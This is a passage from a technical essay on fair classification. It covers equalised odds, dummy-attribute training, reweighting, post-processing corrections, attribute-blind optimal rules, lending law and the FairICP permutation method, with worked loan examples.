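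Makar and D'Amour tested the idea on 21,232 X-ray studies from the CheXpert dataset, with sex available only in training. They sampled the training data so that 90% of pneumonia patients were women and 90% of healthy patients were men, then varied these shares from 10% to 95% in six test sets. An ordinary neural network performed best when the test data resembled the training data, but got worse quickly as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened or reversed. Models closer to equalised odds had a more stable loss, but models closer to demographic parity did not necessarily. A model trained with a demographic parity penalty violated that criterion less than the best method for equalised odds did, but its loss was less stable.

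Comparing the groups directly at each label was also difficult in this experiment, because each training step used 64 images, with about two men with pneumonia among them on average. A penalty that compared men and women within each diagnosis was volatile, and the resulting model still depended partly on sex. Makar and D'Amour got better results, for both stability and equalised odds, by weighting each person by P(Y)P(A) / P(Y, A) and then comparing the sexes overall. The weights remove the correlation between sex and diagnosis, but they can also be unstable when that correlation is strong. In this experiment, a man with pneumonia had a weight of 6.6 and a woman with pneumonia had a weight of 0.38.

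A developer who expects base rates to change can also adjust the training data. Roh and colleagues estimate the new correlation from a small recent sample with labels and protected attributes. They resample the four combinations of group and label to match it, then apply an existing fairness method. This improved the accuracy and fairness of several methods, including the adversarial one by Zhang and colleagues. The lender would still need to know the group and eventual outcome of some recent applicants, even though the model doesn't use the group.

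Whoever audits a dummy-trained model after such a change should estimate P(A | Y) again, because an outdated estimate can cause false alarms.

### Reweighting the training data

Another approach is to remove the correlation from the training data and then train an ordinary model. *FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) weights each person by the size of their group divided by the number of people in that group with the same label. In the loan example, the weights are 1.25 for repayers and 5 for defaulters in group 0, and 2.5 and 1.67 in group 1. Repayers and defaulters then have the same total weight within each group.

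In a logistic regression with an intercept, the weighted prediction errors add up to zero after training. The method relies on this property, and Yu and colleagues assume that it holds within each group. If it does, then with their weights, the average predicted probability among a group's repayers plus the average among its defaulters must equal 1.

This fixes the sum of the two averages but not the averages themselves, which could be 0.9 and 0.1 in one group and 0.6 and 0.4 in the other. Yu and colleagues guarantee that the average odds difference, which is half the difference between the two groups' sums, is zero on the training data. It is zero in this example, although the groups differ by 30 percentage points at each label. Equal base rates in the weighted data therefore don't produce equalised odds, although they do remove its conflict with calibration.

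The assumption about errors within groups also depends on the model. If a logistic regression takes the protected attribute as an input, as theirs does, its errors add up to zero in each of two groups, but the errors of an attribute-blind model need not. In the loan example, the only feature is whether the applicant has a long-held account. Weighting lowers the estimated chance of repayment from 90% to 78% for applicants who have one, and from 27% to 22% for the others. The lender still approves the first set of applicants and refuses the second, so the gaps of 30 and 20 points remain.

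In experiments on eight datasets, Yu and colleagues found that weighting often helped. With census income data, the median average odds difference, calculated from predicted probabilities, fell from 0.14 to 0.02 on new data. The corresponding gap among people with the positive label fell only from 0.14 to 0.09, and accuracy fell from 85% to 81%. There can also be a gap in decisions when the probabilities show none. On the training data for credit card defaults, the average odds difference was zero for the probabilities but 0.12 for the decisions.

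Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, studied when this kind of balancing works. They used weights that make label and attribute independent, as Makar and D'Amour did. In one experiment, a network classified handwritten digits as small or large, and the attribute was the colour of a strip of noise at the top of each image. Balancing removed the correlation between colour and label, so the network could no longer predict the label better by using the colour. The violation of equalised odds fell from 0.54 to 0.02, and accuracy on data without the correlation rose from 72% to 88%.

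Balancing failed when the colour depended on both the label and the attribute. The colour still helped predict the label in balanced data, and the violation was 0.55. The account feature in the loan example is similar, because it is related to repayment and, among people with the same outcome, to the group. For such cases, Schrouff and colleagues recommend penalising dependence on the attribute given the label, as the dummy method does. They also prove that balancing the data first can interfere with a fairness penalty, so a developer who combines the two should compare the result with that of the penalty alone.

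That check should use data with the original base rates. Balanced data can also make a model look fairer than it is if the labels are biased. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a study by Sariola and colleagues (2026), who resampled hiring data to equalise base rates. Conventional measures then indicated parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

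## What it costs to predict without the attribute

A lender that trains with dummy attributes does not need to know an applicant's group when it decides on a loan. But if the lender could use the group at that point, it could choose other methods, some of which would make fewer errors.

### The law on using the attribute

Many lenders don't know an applicant's race, and the law may forbid those that do from using it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, part of the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the United States, bars creditors from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless another law permits or requires it. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, as long as age does not count against applicants who are 62 or over.

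These rules prohibit separate cutoffs for different racial groups, and they may also restrict training. The official commentary bars creditors from evaluating creditworthiness with information that they are allowed to use only for a self-test. An audit of a finished model looks like a self-test, but training a model on applicants' race is harder to classify, and the text does not mention it.

The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* reports that on April 22, 2026, the agency removed the "effects test" from the regulation and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact, meaning a neutral policy with unequal effects. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says that the rule took effect on July 21 and that courts might not accept the agency's interpretation. Neutral criteria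 remain illegal if somebody designed or applied them as proxies with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people by protected characteristic. American lenders therefore have less legal reason than before to correct unequal error rates, and a model that corrects them through proxies may still carry some legal risk.

European law has moved towards allowing the attribute in training and audits. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, 2026 added Article 4a to the AI Act. This article gives providers of high-risk AI systems a legal basis for processing special-category data to detect and correct bias. DLA Piper explains that they may do so only as far as strictly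 necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not serve the purpose. This permission fits training and audits better than routine use of ethnicity in individual decisions.

### Correcting a finished model

Hardt and colleagues proposed the main alternative to training for equalised odds, which is to change some of a finished model's decisions at random. The probability of a change depends on the decision and the person's group, so with two groups and yes-or-no decisions there are four probabilities to choose. The expected number of errors and the two conditions for equalised odds are all linear in these probabilities, so a linear program can find the combination that meets the conditions with the fewest expected errors.

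In the loan example, the correction keeps a share p of group 0's approvals and reverses a share q of group 1's refusals. Equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates require

0.9p = 0.6 + 0.4q

0.3p = 0.1 + 0.9q

The solution is p = 0.725 and q = 0.130, so the lender withdraws 27.5% of group 0's approvals and reverses 13.0% of group 1's refusals.

| Group | Outcome | Approved before | Approved after |
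|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Repays | 432 of 480 (90%) | 313 (65.2%) |
| 0 | Defaults | 36 of 120 (30%) | 26 (21.7%) |
| 1 | Repays | 96 of 160 (60%) | 104 (65.2%) |
| 1 | Defaults | 24 of 240 (10%) | 52 (21.7%) |

Errors rise from 172 to about 301. The correction adds this many because it cannot use the information behind the original decision. In group 0, 92% of the approvals it withdraws belong to people who would repay, and in group 1, 77% of the refusals it reverses belong to people who would default.

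The correction has more options when the model outputs a score, because the lender can set a different cutoff for each group and may need less randomness. For yes-or-no labels, Hardt and colleagues prove that correcting the ideal score, P(Y = 1 | X, A), gives the best rule that satisfies equalised odds. If each error has a loss of at most 1, correcting an imperfect score gives an average loss that exceeds the best rule's by at most 2√2 times the imperfect score's distance from the ideal one. This distance is the largest difference between the two scores' approval rates, at any cutoff, in any combination of group and label.

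More recent corrections are designed to change fewer decisions. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, choose target error rates and then reach them with the fewest expected changes to decisions. Their method also needs the attribute at prediction time.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues give an example in which a correction fails badly. The label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the group matches the label for 95% of people, and a feature matches it for 90%, independently of the group once the label is known. A model trained only to minimise errors follows the group and ignores the feature. Its predictions depend only on the group, so the correction can satisfy equalised odds only by treating everybody alike, which makes half the decisions wrong. A rule that follows the feature satisfies equalised odds with 10% errors and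 doesn't use the group.

This failure disappears if the developer keeps the probabilities from an unrestricted model, because they still reflect the feature. It returns if the model may use only one input. Xian and Zhao (2024) reply in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* that such cases seem uncommon in practice. They cite a study of real data by Cruz and Hardt (2024), in which correction after training gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than training for fairness.

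Woodworth and colleagues recommend training a model under a fairness constraint on half the data, then correcting it on the other half. After the correction, the bound on the remaining violation does not depend on how complex the model is. A lender without the attribute can take only the first step. Woodworth and colleagues prove that the violation left after that step can grow with the number of models that training chooses from.

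### The best rule without the attribute

Without A, the best rule has to get its information about the group from the features. Xian and Zhao derive its form for any number of classes. For two groups and yes-or-no decisions, their result amounts to approving an applicant with features x if

P(Y = 1 | x) > ½ + Σ_y κ_y · [ p(x | A = 0, Y = y) − p(x | A = 1, Y = y) ] / p(x)

The developer sets κ₀ and κ₁ so that both conditions of equalised odds hold, and the rule may have to randomise when its two sides are equal. If group 1 has too few approvals at both labels, κ₀ and κ₁ are typically both positive. The cutoff is then lower for applicants whose features are more common in group 1 than in group 0 among people with the same outcome. To calculate the cutoff, the developer needs a second model that predicts group and outcome jointly from the features.

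Several other papers derive similar rules. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that with several protected attributes, the cutoff shifts by a weighted sum of the probabilities that the person belongs to each group. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* treats a model that knows the group as the special case in which these probabilities are always 0 or 1. How much worse a model does without knowing the group therefore depends on how well the features reveal it.

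In the loan example, a fair lender that doesn't use the protected attribute has to give everybody the same chance of approval. Its best rule is to approve everybody, which makes 360 errors, compared with 301 for the correction that uses the group.

Now suppose the lender also records the language each applicant speaks at home. The language matches the applicant's group in 90% of cases and is otherwise unrelated to the account or repayment. The most accurate rule still ignores the language and makes 172 errors, but the best attribute-blind rule under equalised odds uses it.

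| Long-held account | Home language typical of | Approved by the most accurate rule | Approved by the best fair rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Group 0 | 100% | 67% |
| Yes | Group 1 | 100% | 100% |
| No | Group 0 | 0% | 0% |
| No | Group 1 | 0% | 16% |

This rule makes 313 errors. If the language always matched the group, the rule would make 301, the same as with the group itself. If the language matched in only 70% of cases, the rule would make 359, hardly better than approving everybody.

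In practice the developer also has to learn the second model from data. Xian and Zhao prove that errors in this model add to the violation of equalised odds, and that they reduce accuracy more when the permitted violation is small. If the developer requires exact equality, any error makes their bound on the lost accuracy useless. The rule stays fair if the second model is multicalibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities are right on average within every relevant subset of people.

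*Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) calculates how the accuracy lost by predicting without the protected attribute depends on sample size. Its main results concern equal opportunity, which requires only that true positive rates match across groups. When the group is unknown, the bound on extra errors includes an additional term for mistakes in predicting the group. This term grows with how far the fairness constraint moves the cutoff. If the permitted gap in true positive rates is too small for the amount of data, every method that respects it with high probability does substantially worse than the best fair rule in some populations.

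They also offer a correction for finished models that keeps the gap in true positive rates below a chosen limit with high probability, whether or not the group is known when the model is used. The dummy method has no such guarantee. Their theorem shows that one is possible, but with the theorem's constants, a limit of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires more than 200 million repayers in each group, which is more data than any lender has.

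### Two simulations with and without the attribute

Romano and colleagues simulated two populations for which we can calculate exactly how much error increases when a model predicts without the protected attribute. In the first, the one with mirror-image groups, a different feature determines the label in each group, and the dummy penalty raised a linear model's overall error from 2.40 to 3.40.

A model given each person's group could use the right feature for that person. Its error would be 1.0 in both groups, the size of the noise, and it would satisfy equalised odds. Most of the fair model's error therefore comes from predicting without the group.

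Some of the increase in error also comes from imperfect training. Equalised odds requires a linear model here to give both features the same weight, and the best such model has a weight of 2.7 and an error of 3.02. The trained model's error is 3.40, so the fairness constraint accounts for only about 0.6 of the increase of 1.0.

The second simulation, in the supplement, compares models with and without the attribute A. Both features have the same distribution in both groups, so by themselves they contain no information about the group. The label is 2X₁ + X₂ plus noise for the majority, which is 90% of the population, and X₁ + 2X₂ plus noise for the minority. Romano and colleagues trained neural networks on 500 people and tested them on 2,000. The last column of the table shows the overall error of the best linear rule, calculated from the population, with separate weights for each group where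 the model includes A.

| Model | Majority error | Minority error | Overall error | Best linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without A | 1.020 | 1.659 | 1.098 | 1.086 |
| Dummy penalty, without A | 1.303 | 1.240 | 1.297 | 1.225 |
| Ordinary, with A | 1.007 | 1.175 | 1.025 | 1.000 |
| Dummy penalty, with A | 1.061 | 1.053 | 1.061 | 1.000 |

The group headings in the supplement's table appear to be swapped. The first column of errors is labelled as the minority's, but the overall errors make sense only if that column belongs to the 90% majority.

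The penalty raised the overall error by 18% without A and by 3.5% with A. With A, it need not in principle have raised the error at all, because a model with the correct weights for each group satisfies equalised odds. The ordinary model with A fell short of this, probably because it had only about 50 minority members to learn from. If so, more data would improve both accuracy and fairness. Without A, more data would bring the fair model closer to 1.225 but would not remove the conflict between accuracy and fairness.

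In the first simulation, the covariance term in the penalty contributes nothing apart from chance variation, because the predictions of any linear model average zero in both groups. The discriminator must have produced the improvement by itself. The weaker fairness condition that Woodworth and colleagues suggest for easier training,

cov(Ŷ, A) · var(Y) = cov(Ŷ, Y) · cov(Y, A)

would also have corrected nothing, since both sides are zero for every linear model.

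In both simulations, the label has the same distribution in each group. The simulations therefore don't measure how much worse a model does without the attribute in the harder case, where attribute and outcome are correlated.

### Levelling down

Critics of equal error rates object that a developer can achieve them by "levelling down", which means making predictions worse for the better-served group without much benefit to anyone else. The objection applies to the design of the correction by Hardt and colleagues, who write that its performance is "determined by the minimum performance among all protected groups". Xian and Zhao say their version adds noise to the scores of the group that the model predicts better.

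In the loan example, the corrected model denies loans to 119 more repayers in group 0 so that 8 more repayers in group 1 can have one. It also makes more errors in group 1, 108 instead of 88, because it approves 28 more defaulters there. A loan that ends in default is of doubtful benefit to the borrower, so group 1 may gain very little.

The lender could level up instead. Approving 90% of repayers and 77.5% of defaulters in both groups satisfies equalised odds without lowering either group's approval rate among repayers. This makes 343 errors, and most of the additional errors are approved loans that default. Equal opportunity can be met with fewer errors, 286, because the lender could leave group 0 alone and reverse three quarters of group 1's refusals. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 90%, but the false positive rate would be 30% in group 0 and 77.5% in group 1. Levelling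 down is the best choice under equalised odds only because the calculation weights refusing a repayer and approving a defaulter equally.

Hardt and colleagues defend the extra errors as an incentive. The requirement shifts the burden of poor predictions from the people whom the model predicts badly to the lender, which loses money until it finds better information about them. If the lender could predict repayment in group 1 as well as it does in group 0, with rates of 90% and 30%, it would satisfy equalised odds with 172 errors, the same number as before the correction. This defence holds only if such information exists and the lender can get it. Until then, the lender's lack of information harms applicants in both groups.

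The simulations by Romano and colleagues are less extreme. When the model did not know the group, minority errors fell by 40% in the first simulation and 25% in the second. But majority errors rose, and because the majority was nine times as large, overall error rose both times. A developer who wants to avoid levelling down should compare each group's errors before and after training, because neither the dummy penalty nor the hypothesis test shows them.

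### The proxy objection

Lipton and colleagues make a more basic criticism of models that use the attribute in training but not in prediction. They argue that if other features are correlated with the attribute, training will make the model treat groups differently through those features, which defeats the purpose of leaving the attribute out. If the features reveal the group only partly, the model will also discriminate within groups. It will also usually lose more accuracy for the same degree of parity than a model that uses the attribute openly.

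*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) illustrates this with hair length. A hiring model that must select men and women at equal rates (demographic parity), without access to their sex, can favour long hair. This hurts women with short hair and helps men with long hair, though hair has nothing to do with the job. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) proves that the best attribute-blind predictions under demographic parity depend in effect on an estimate of the person's group.

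The language example shows that the objection also applies to equalised odds. The most accurate rule does not use the language, and the fair rule uses it only because it reveals the group. Under the fair rule, the two groups' average approval rates match among repayers and among defaulters, but these averages hide large differences.

| Repayers | Home language | Approved by the most accurate rule | Approved by the best fair rule |
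|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | Typical of group 0 | 90% | 61% |
| Group 0 | Typical of group 1 | 90% | 92% |
| Group 1 | Typical of group 1 | 60% | 66% |
| Group 1 | Typical of group 0 | 60% | 40% |

Group 1's repayers are approved more often on average than before, but for those who speak the other group's language, the chance of approval falls by a third. An audit for equalised odds cannot detect this. To find it, the lender would have to compare approval rates within each group, feature by feature.

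One reply is that training for equalised odds can sometimes reduce the use of proxies. The effect depends on why the groups' predictions differ, as the two cases constructed by Hardt and colleagues illustrate. In the first, training towards equalised odds would remove a proxy, the applicant's language, from the score. In the second, the best fair score is income minus a term for the group, an adjustment they call "corrective discrimination". An attribute-blind model can make that adjustment only through proxies, so the objection fully applies to the second case.

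Lipton and colleagues compare attribute-blind models with models that use the attribute openly, and the second simulation by Romano and colleagues supports them on accuracy. Another reply, a practical one, is that American lenders may not use race openly. They must choose between an attribute-blind model trained for equalised odds and one trained only for accuracy, which may also rely on proxies, usually to the disadvantage of the group with the lower base rate. But the legal argument for the first model is weaker than it looks, because a rule that gives weight to home language only to change a group's approval rate resembles the intentional proxies that the American regulation still prohibits. A court might not care that an optimiser chose the feature.

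### Counterfactual fairness

One reviewer of the paper by Romano and colleagues also raised unfairness by proxy and asked for a comparison, in both method and experiments, with counterfactual fairness. This criterion, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that the prediction for a person would have been the same if they had belonged to another group. To check this, the developer has to draw a causal graph of which variables influence which, estimate it, and use it to work out the effects of changing the person's group. Changing only the attribute in the person's record is not enough, because belonging to another group might also have changed their schooling, income and postcode.

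A second reviewer also asked for a discussion of causal work and offered to raise the paper's score in return. The first reviewer later wrote that the authors had not responded constructively. The published experiments compare the dummy method only with the two earlier penalties and ordinary training.

A perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds, but it can violate counterfactual fairness. If a person's group affects their chance of repaying, for example through discrimination by employers, some people would have received a different prediction had they belonged to another group. Equalised odds allows this because it conditions on the recorded outcome.

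A causal graph could also distinguish the two cases that Hardt and colleagues constructed, which no audit of predictions, labels and attributes can do. But the developer would have to supply the graph, because Hardt and colleagues show that even data on all the features fit both causal structures. Counterfactual fairness therefore replaces a criterion that an auditor can check from records with one that depends on causal assumptions. The reviewer was right that it answers questions the dummy method does not address, such as why a particular person got a particular prediction. But an experiment could not have settled which method is better, because each would score better on its own criterion.

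### When the attribute is missing from training too

The dummy method needs the real attribute of everyone in the training data, both to estimate P(A | Y) and to compare with the dummies. Many organisations have never collected it. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) derives optimal rules for when the attribute is missing only at prediction. It calls the case where the attribute is also missing in training a very different problem and does not address it.

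The usual workaround is to predict the attribute with a model trained on other data, for example predicting race from surname and address. The developer could then use the predicted group Â in place of A. Training would push the model towards Ŷ ⊥ Â | Y, which is not the same as equalised odds.

How much the difference matters depends on who is misclassified. Suppose the lender's attribute predictor puts 160 of the 640 repayers in group 1, but 16 of them belong to group 0, and it puts 16 members of group 1 in group 0, so only 5% of repayers are in the wrong group. If these mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions within each real group, the true gap of 30 percentage points is measured as 26, and an audit would still find it.

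The worst case is much less favourable, because a measured gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of 13 points in either direction. Suppose a new model approves 82.5% of repayers in both predicted groups. If the lender approved all 16 repayers wrongly placed in group 1 and refused the 16 wrongly left out of it, the true positive rates would be 72.5% in group 1 and 85.8% in group 0. With the opposite pattern, they would be 92.5% and 79.2%. Such a pattern is plausible if the same features, such as the applicant's address, influence both the predicted group and the loan decision.

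*Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (2022) derives the conditions under which a classifier minimises this worst-case violation, given the predicted attributes. It then generalises the correction by Hardt and colleagues, which chooses four probabilities with a linear program, to obtain such a classifier without access to A. A lender can limit its worst case this way, but it can't check whether its model satisfies equalised odds without the real attribute for at least some people whose outcomes it knows.

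## Other ways to make the dummies, tested in simulation

P(A | Y) is hard to estimate when A combines several attributes, such as race, sex and age, because the training data contain few people with any given combination.

Treating each attribute separately would be easier, but it can miss violations. Suppose the four combinations of two races and two sexes are equally common among a lender's repayers. Among these repayers, the lender approves 90% of women of the first race and men of the second, but only 60% of men of the first race and women of the second. Each race and each sex has an approval rate of 75%, so an audit of either attribute alone finds no gap. Lai and Guan give this problem, known as fairness gerrymandering, as a reason to train on all the attributes together.

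Two later methods still compare real and dummy triples but make the dummies without modelling P(A | Y). FairICP, which Lai and Guan published at ICML in 2025, shuffles the real attributes among people, with some shuffles more likely than others. Sohn and colleagues make every shuffle equally likely and correct the result with weights.

### Permuting the real attributes

In FairICP, each person's dummy is the complete set of attributes of somebody in the training data, so race, sex and age occur together in the dummies exactly as they do among real people. A permutation π gives person i the attributes of person π(i). FairICP (for "inverse conditional permutation") picks π with probability

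P(π | **A**, **Y**) = Πᵢ q(Yᵢ | A_π(i)) / Σ_π′ Πᵢ q(Yᵢ | A_π′(i))

Here **A** and **Y** are the lists of everyone's attributes and labels, q(y | a) is the probability or density of label y for a person with attributes a, and the sum runs over all permutations. An arrangement is more likely when people's labels are plausible for the attributes it assigns them. The formula does not use the predictions.

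Bayes' rule shows why these probabilities are right:

q(Yᵢ | A_π(i)) = P(A_π(i) | Yᵢ) · P(Yᵢ) / P(A_π(i))

When we multiply this over all people, the product of the P(Yᵢ) is the same for every permutation. So is the product of the P(A_π(i)), because a permutation only changes the order of its factors. Both products cancel from the fraction, which leaves

Πᵢ P(A_π(i) | Yᵢ) / Σ_π′ Πᵢ P(A_π′(i) | Yᵢ)

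This is the probability that the real attributes would have come in this order, given everyone's label and the set of attribute values in the data. Berrett and colleagues use the same distribution in their permutation test, but calculate it from a model of A given Y. Romano and colleagues had also applied Bayes' rule to a model of Y given A when they estimated P(A | Y) for two groups. They still needed the group shares P(A), which are hard to estimate when there are many combinations of attributes. FairICP doesn't need these shares because they cancel out in its calculation.

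For example, suppose three patients had 2, 5 and 8 medical visits last year. A model predicts 4, 5 and 6 visits for them, respectively, from their age and sex, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 3. A permutation's weight is proportional to exp(−S/18), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each patient's actual number of visits and the number predicted from the attributes the permutation assigns them.

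| Patient with 2 visits gets attributes of | Patient with 5 visits gets attributes of | Patient with 8 visits gets attributes of | S | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Second | Third | 8 | 0.641 | 29.1% |
| Second | First | Third | 14 | 0.459 | 20.9% |
| First | Third | Second | 14 | 0.459 | 20.9% |
| Second | Third | First | 26 | 0.236 | 10.7% |
| Third | First | Second | 26 | 0.236 | 10.7% |
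| Third | Second | First | 32 | 0.169 | 7.7% |

The patient with 8 visits keeps their own attributes half the time, compared with a third of the time under an even shuffle. This preserves the link between attributes and label, as the original dummies do.

Nobody can list all the permutations of 500 people, since there are more than 10¹¹³⁴ of them. Lai and Guan therefore use a sampler from Berrett and colleagues that needs only pairs. It divides people into random pairs, decides for each pair whether to swap their attributes, and repeats this many times with new pairs. The odds of a swap between i and j are

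[q(Yᵢ | Aⱼ) · q(Yⱼ | Aᵢ)] / [q(Yᵢ | Aᵢ) · q(Yⱼ | Aⱼ)]

In the loan example, 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 repay. Suppose a repayer in group 0 and a defaulter in group 1 each hold their own attribute. The odds of a swap are (0.4 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.6), or 1 to 6, so they swap one time in seven. Two repayers swap half the time, whatever their groups. After many rounds, about 160 repayers hold the value 1, the same number as in the real data, but they are a random selection of repayers.

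### What the FairICP theorem proves

The published theorem concerns a fixed model and assumes that q is the true distribution. Under these conditions, if equalised odds holds, replacing the real attributes with the permuted ones does not change the joint distribution of the lists of predictions, attributes and labels.

Training pushes the two distributions together in the hope that equalised odds will follow, so it relies on the converse. The April 2024 preprint of Lai and Guan included a converse: if the two distributions match, the predictions are independent of the attributes given the labels and the set of attribute values, and equalised odds holds approximately in large samples. The published version leaves it out.

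A short argument shows that the converse is nevertheless true, and exactly so. If the lists match, swapping the attributes of two people doesn't change how likely their predictions are:

P(ŷ₁ | a, y₁) · P(ŷ₂ | b, y₂) = P(ŷ₁ | b, y₁) · P(ŷ₂ | a, y₂)

Summing this over every possible ŷ₂ gives P(ŷ₁ | a, y₁) = P(ŷ₁ | b, y₁), which is equalised odds. The argument requires only that a and b are both possible at each of the two labels.

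In practice, the discriminator receives one person's triple at a time instead of whole lists. A person's dummy attributes may then be their own real ones, which hides part of any violation. This happens often with three patients but rarely with 500, unless the label almost determines the attributes. In that case, nearly all the probability falls on the original order, and FairICP misses the same violations as the original method.

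### Why the label is easier to model

The label is a single variable, so modelling it from the attributes is an ordinary prediction problem. Each further attribute adds an input to the model instead of a dimension to the distribution. If the label is a class, the developer can fit any classifier that gives probabilities. For numerical labels, Lai and Guan use a masked autoregressive flow, a neural network that estimates densities and accepts both categorical and numerical inputs.

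A model of A given Y also has to describe how the attributes relate to one another, such as how age varies with sex, and errors in this part of the model can distort permutations based on P(A | Y). FairICP doesn't need to model these relations, because it moves each person's attributes as a set, which keeps the relations the same in every permutation.

The advantage disappears if all the variables are categorical and the developer estimates q by counting. The share of people with a given combination of attributes who repay and the share of repayers who have that combination have the same numerator, and their denominators cancel in the permutation formula, so both models give identical permutations. With 60 combinations of race, sex and age band, FairICP helps only if its model shares information between combinations, for instance by assuming, perhaps wrongly, that age has the same effect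 on repayment in every racial group.

Lai and Guan also compare error bounds, which they describe as heuristic. If the developer models A given Y, the bound on the distortion is the sum, over everyone in the sample, of the total variation distance between the true and the estimated P(A | Yᵢ). For FairICP, the same sum uses the distribution of Y given Aᵢ. The more accurate model therefore has the smaller bound. But neither bound guarantees anything once it exceeds 1, the largest possible total variation distance, and an average distance of 0.01 adds up to 5 for 500 people.

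A simulation of the permutations alone gives more useful evidence. Lai and Guan generated a label that depended on 1, 5 or 10 attributes and added up to 100 irrelevant ones. They fitted each model to 200 people, then compared its permutation probabilities with the true ones. Because there are too many permutations to compare, they used only the original order and the 19,900 orders that swap two people. Over 20 trials, FairICP's probabilities were much closer to the true ones as the number of attributes grew, whether or not the additional attributes were relevant.

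This experiment favoured FairICP because the label was normally distributed around a linear function of the attributes, as FairICP's regression assumed. The competing model assumed normally distributed attributes, but the attributes were skewed. When Lai and Guan replaced both models with the more flexible neural network, both methods did worse, but FairICP still did better than the competing method.

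### Drawing from the overall distribution and reweighting

Sohn and colleagues draw each dummy A′ from the overall distribution P(A), without regard to the label. In practice, they just shuffle the attributes in the training data. As the loan example showed earlier, such dummies have the wrong relation to the label. To correct this, the method gives each dummy a weight, called a density ratio:

β(a, y) = P(a, y) / [P(a) P(y)] = P(a | y) / P(a)

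The weight is above 1 for combinations of attribute and label that are more common than they would be if the two were independent, and below 1 for rarer ones. It enters the dummy half of the discriminator's objective, which the discriminator tries to maximise:

E[log d(Ŷ, A, Y)] + E[β(A′, Y) · log(1 − d(Ŷ, A′, Y))]

In the loan example, everybody has a 40% chance of being given the dummy value 1. Group 1 makes up 25% of repayers, so a repayer with this value gets a weight of 0.25/0.4, or 0.625. Group 1 makes up two thirds of defaulters, so a defaulter with this value gets a weight of (2/3)/0.4, or about 1.67.

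| Outcome | Decision | Expected dummies with value 1 | β | Weighted count | Count under the original method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repays | Approved | 211.2 | 0.625 | 132 | 132 |
| Repays | Refused | 44.8 | 0.625 | 28 | 28 |
| Defaults | Approved | 24 | 1.67 | 40 | 40 |
| Defaults | Refused | 120 | 1.67 | 200 | 200 |

The weights restore every count, so an ideal discriminator faces the same task as in the original method. Sohn and colleagues weight dummies drawn independently of the label so that they look like real people. Makar and D'Amour do the reverse in their X-ray experiment, using the inverse of β to weight real people so that attribute and label look independent.

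If the attribute and label are both categorical, the developer can calculate β from counts. Otherwise, the developer trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs (A, Y) from shuffled pairs (A′, Y). If the classifier gives a pair a probability p of being real, β is p/(1 − p).

Sohn and colleagues argue that β is usually easier to learn than a sampler for P(A | Y), though they concede that this is debatable. Learning β is a binary classification task, which modern networks handle well on tabular data whatever the number or type of attributes. A sampler for mixed attributes may need a generative model, and even one that seems to work may learn which values can occur without learning how often they occur.

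Their direct check of β is too easy to settle the matter. With two groups and two labels, the network's estimates were within about 1.3% of the true ratios, but counting would have worked as well. The argument also leaves out the effect of large weights. If a combination of attributes makes up 1% of the population but 20% of the people with a given label, its β for that label is 20. An even shuffle rarely gives those people this combination, and when it does, that one dummy has a weight of 20. This makes the penalty noisier than with dummies drawn from P(A | Y), even if β is exactly right.

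Errors in β may matter less than the correction implies. In an experiment on benchmark datasets, Sohn and colleagues set β to 1 for everyone and got almost the same results. They present this as robustness, but it is partly expected in theory, because with an ideal discriminator, equalised odds minimises the penalty for any positive weights. The same is true when the developer draws dummies from a wrong estimate of P(A | Y). The main benefit of the weights is that the discriminator doesn't have to learn how attribute and label are related.

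The pseudocode in the supplement looks up β for a person's real attribute instead of the dummy, which may be only a misprint. In the loan example, this would give the group with dummy value 1 a weighted count of 280 repayers instead of 160. Anyone implementing the method should therefore follow the formula.

### Kernel partial correlation

To compare methods with several attributes at once, Lai and Guan needed a single measure of how far a model is from equalised odds. They chose the kernel partial correlation, which Huang, Deb and Sen proposed in 2022. For equalised odds it is

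ρ² = E[ MMD²(P(Ŷ | A, Y), P(Ŷ | Y)) ] / E[ MMD²(δ_Ŷ, P(Ŷ | Y)) ]

where MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy between two distributions, and δ_Ŷ is the distribution that puts all its probability on the prediction the person actually received. The numerator measures how much the attributes change the distribution of predictions among people with the same label. The denominator measures how much predictions vary at a given label in total. The ratio is 0 if and only if equalised odds holds, and 1 if the label and the attributes together determine the prediction.

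For yes-or-no decisions, ρ² is the fraction of the variance remaining once the label is known that is explained by the group. In the loan example, that variance averages 0.1424, of which the group explains 0.0140, so ρ² is about 0.10. A ρ² that looks small can therefore correspond to gaps of 30 and 20 percentage points. Like the training penalty, ρ² shrinks for small groups, because its numerator contains the same factor p(1 − p), where p is the group's share of people with a given label.

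Unlike a p-value from dummy attributes, ρ² can be estimated without a model of A given Y or of Y given A. A software package estimates it by comparing the predictions for people with similar labels and attributes. The estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows, but similar people are hard to find among 400 test points with ten attributes.

### The FairICP simulations

Lai and Guan trained models on two simulated populations:

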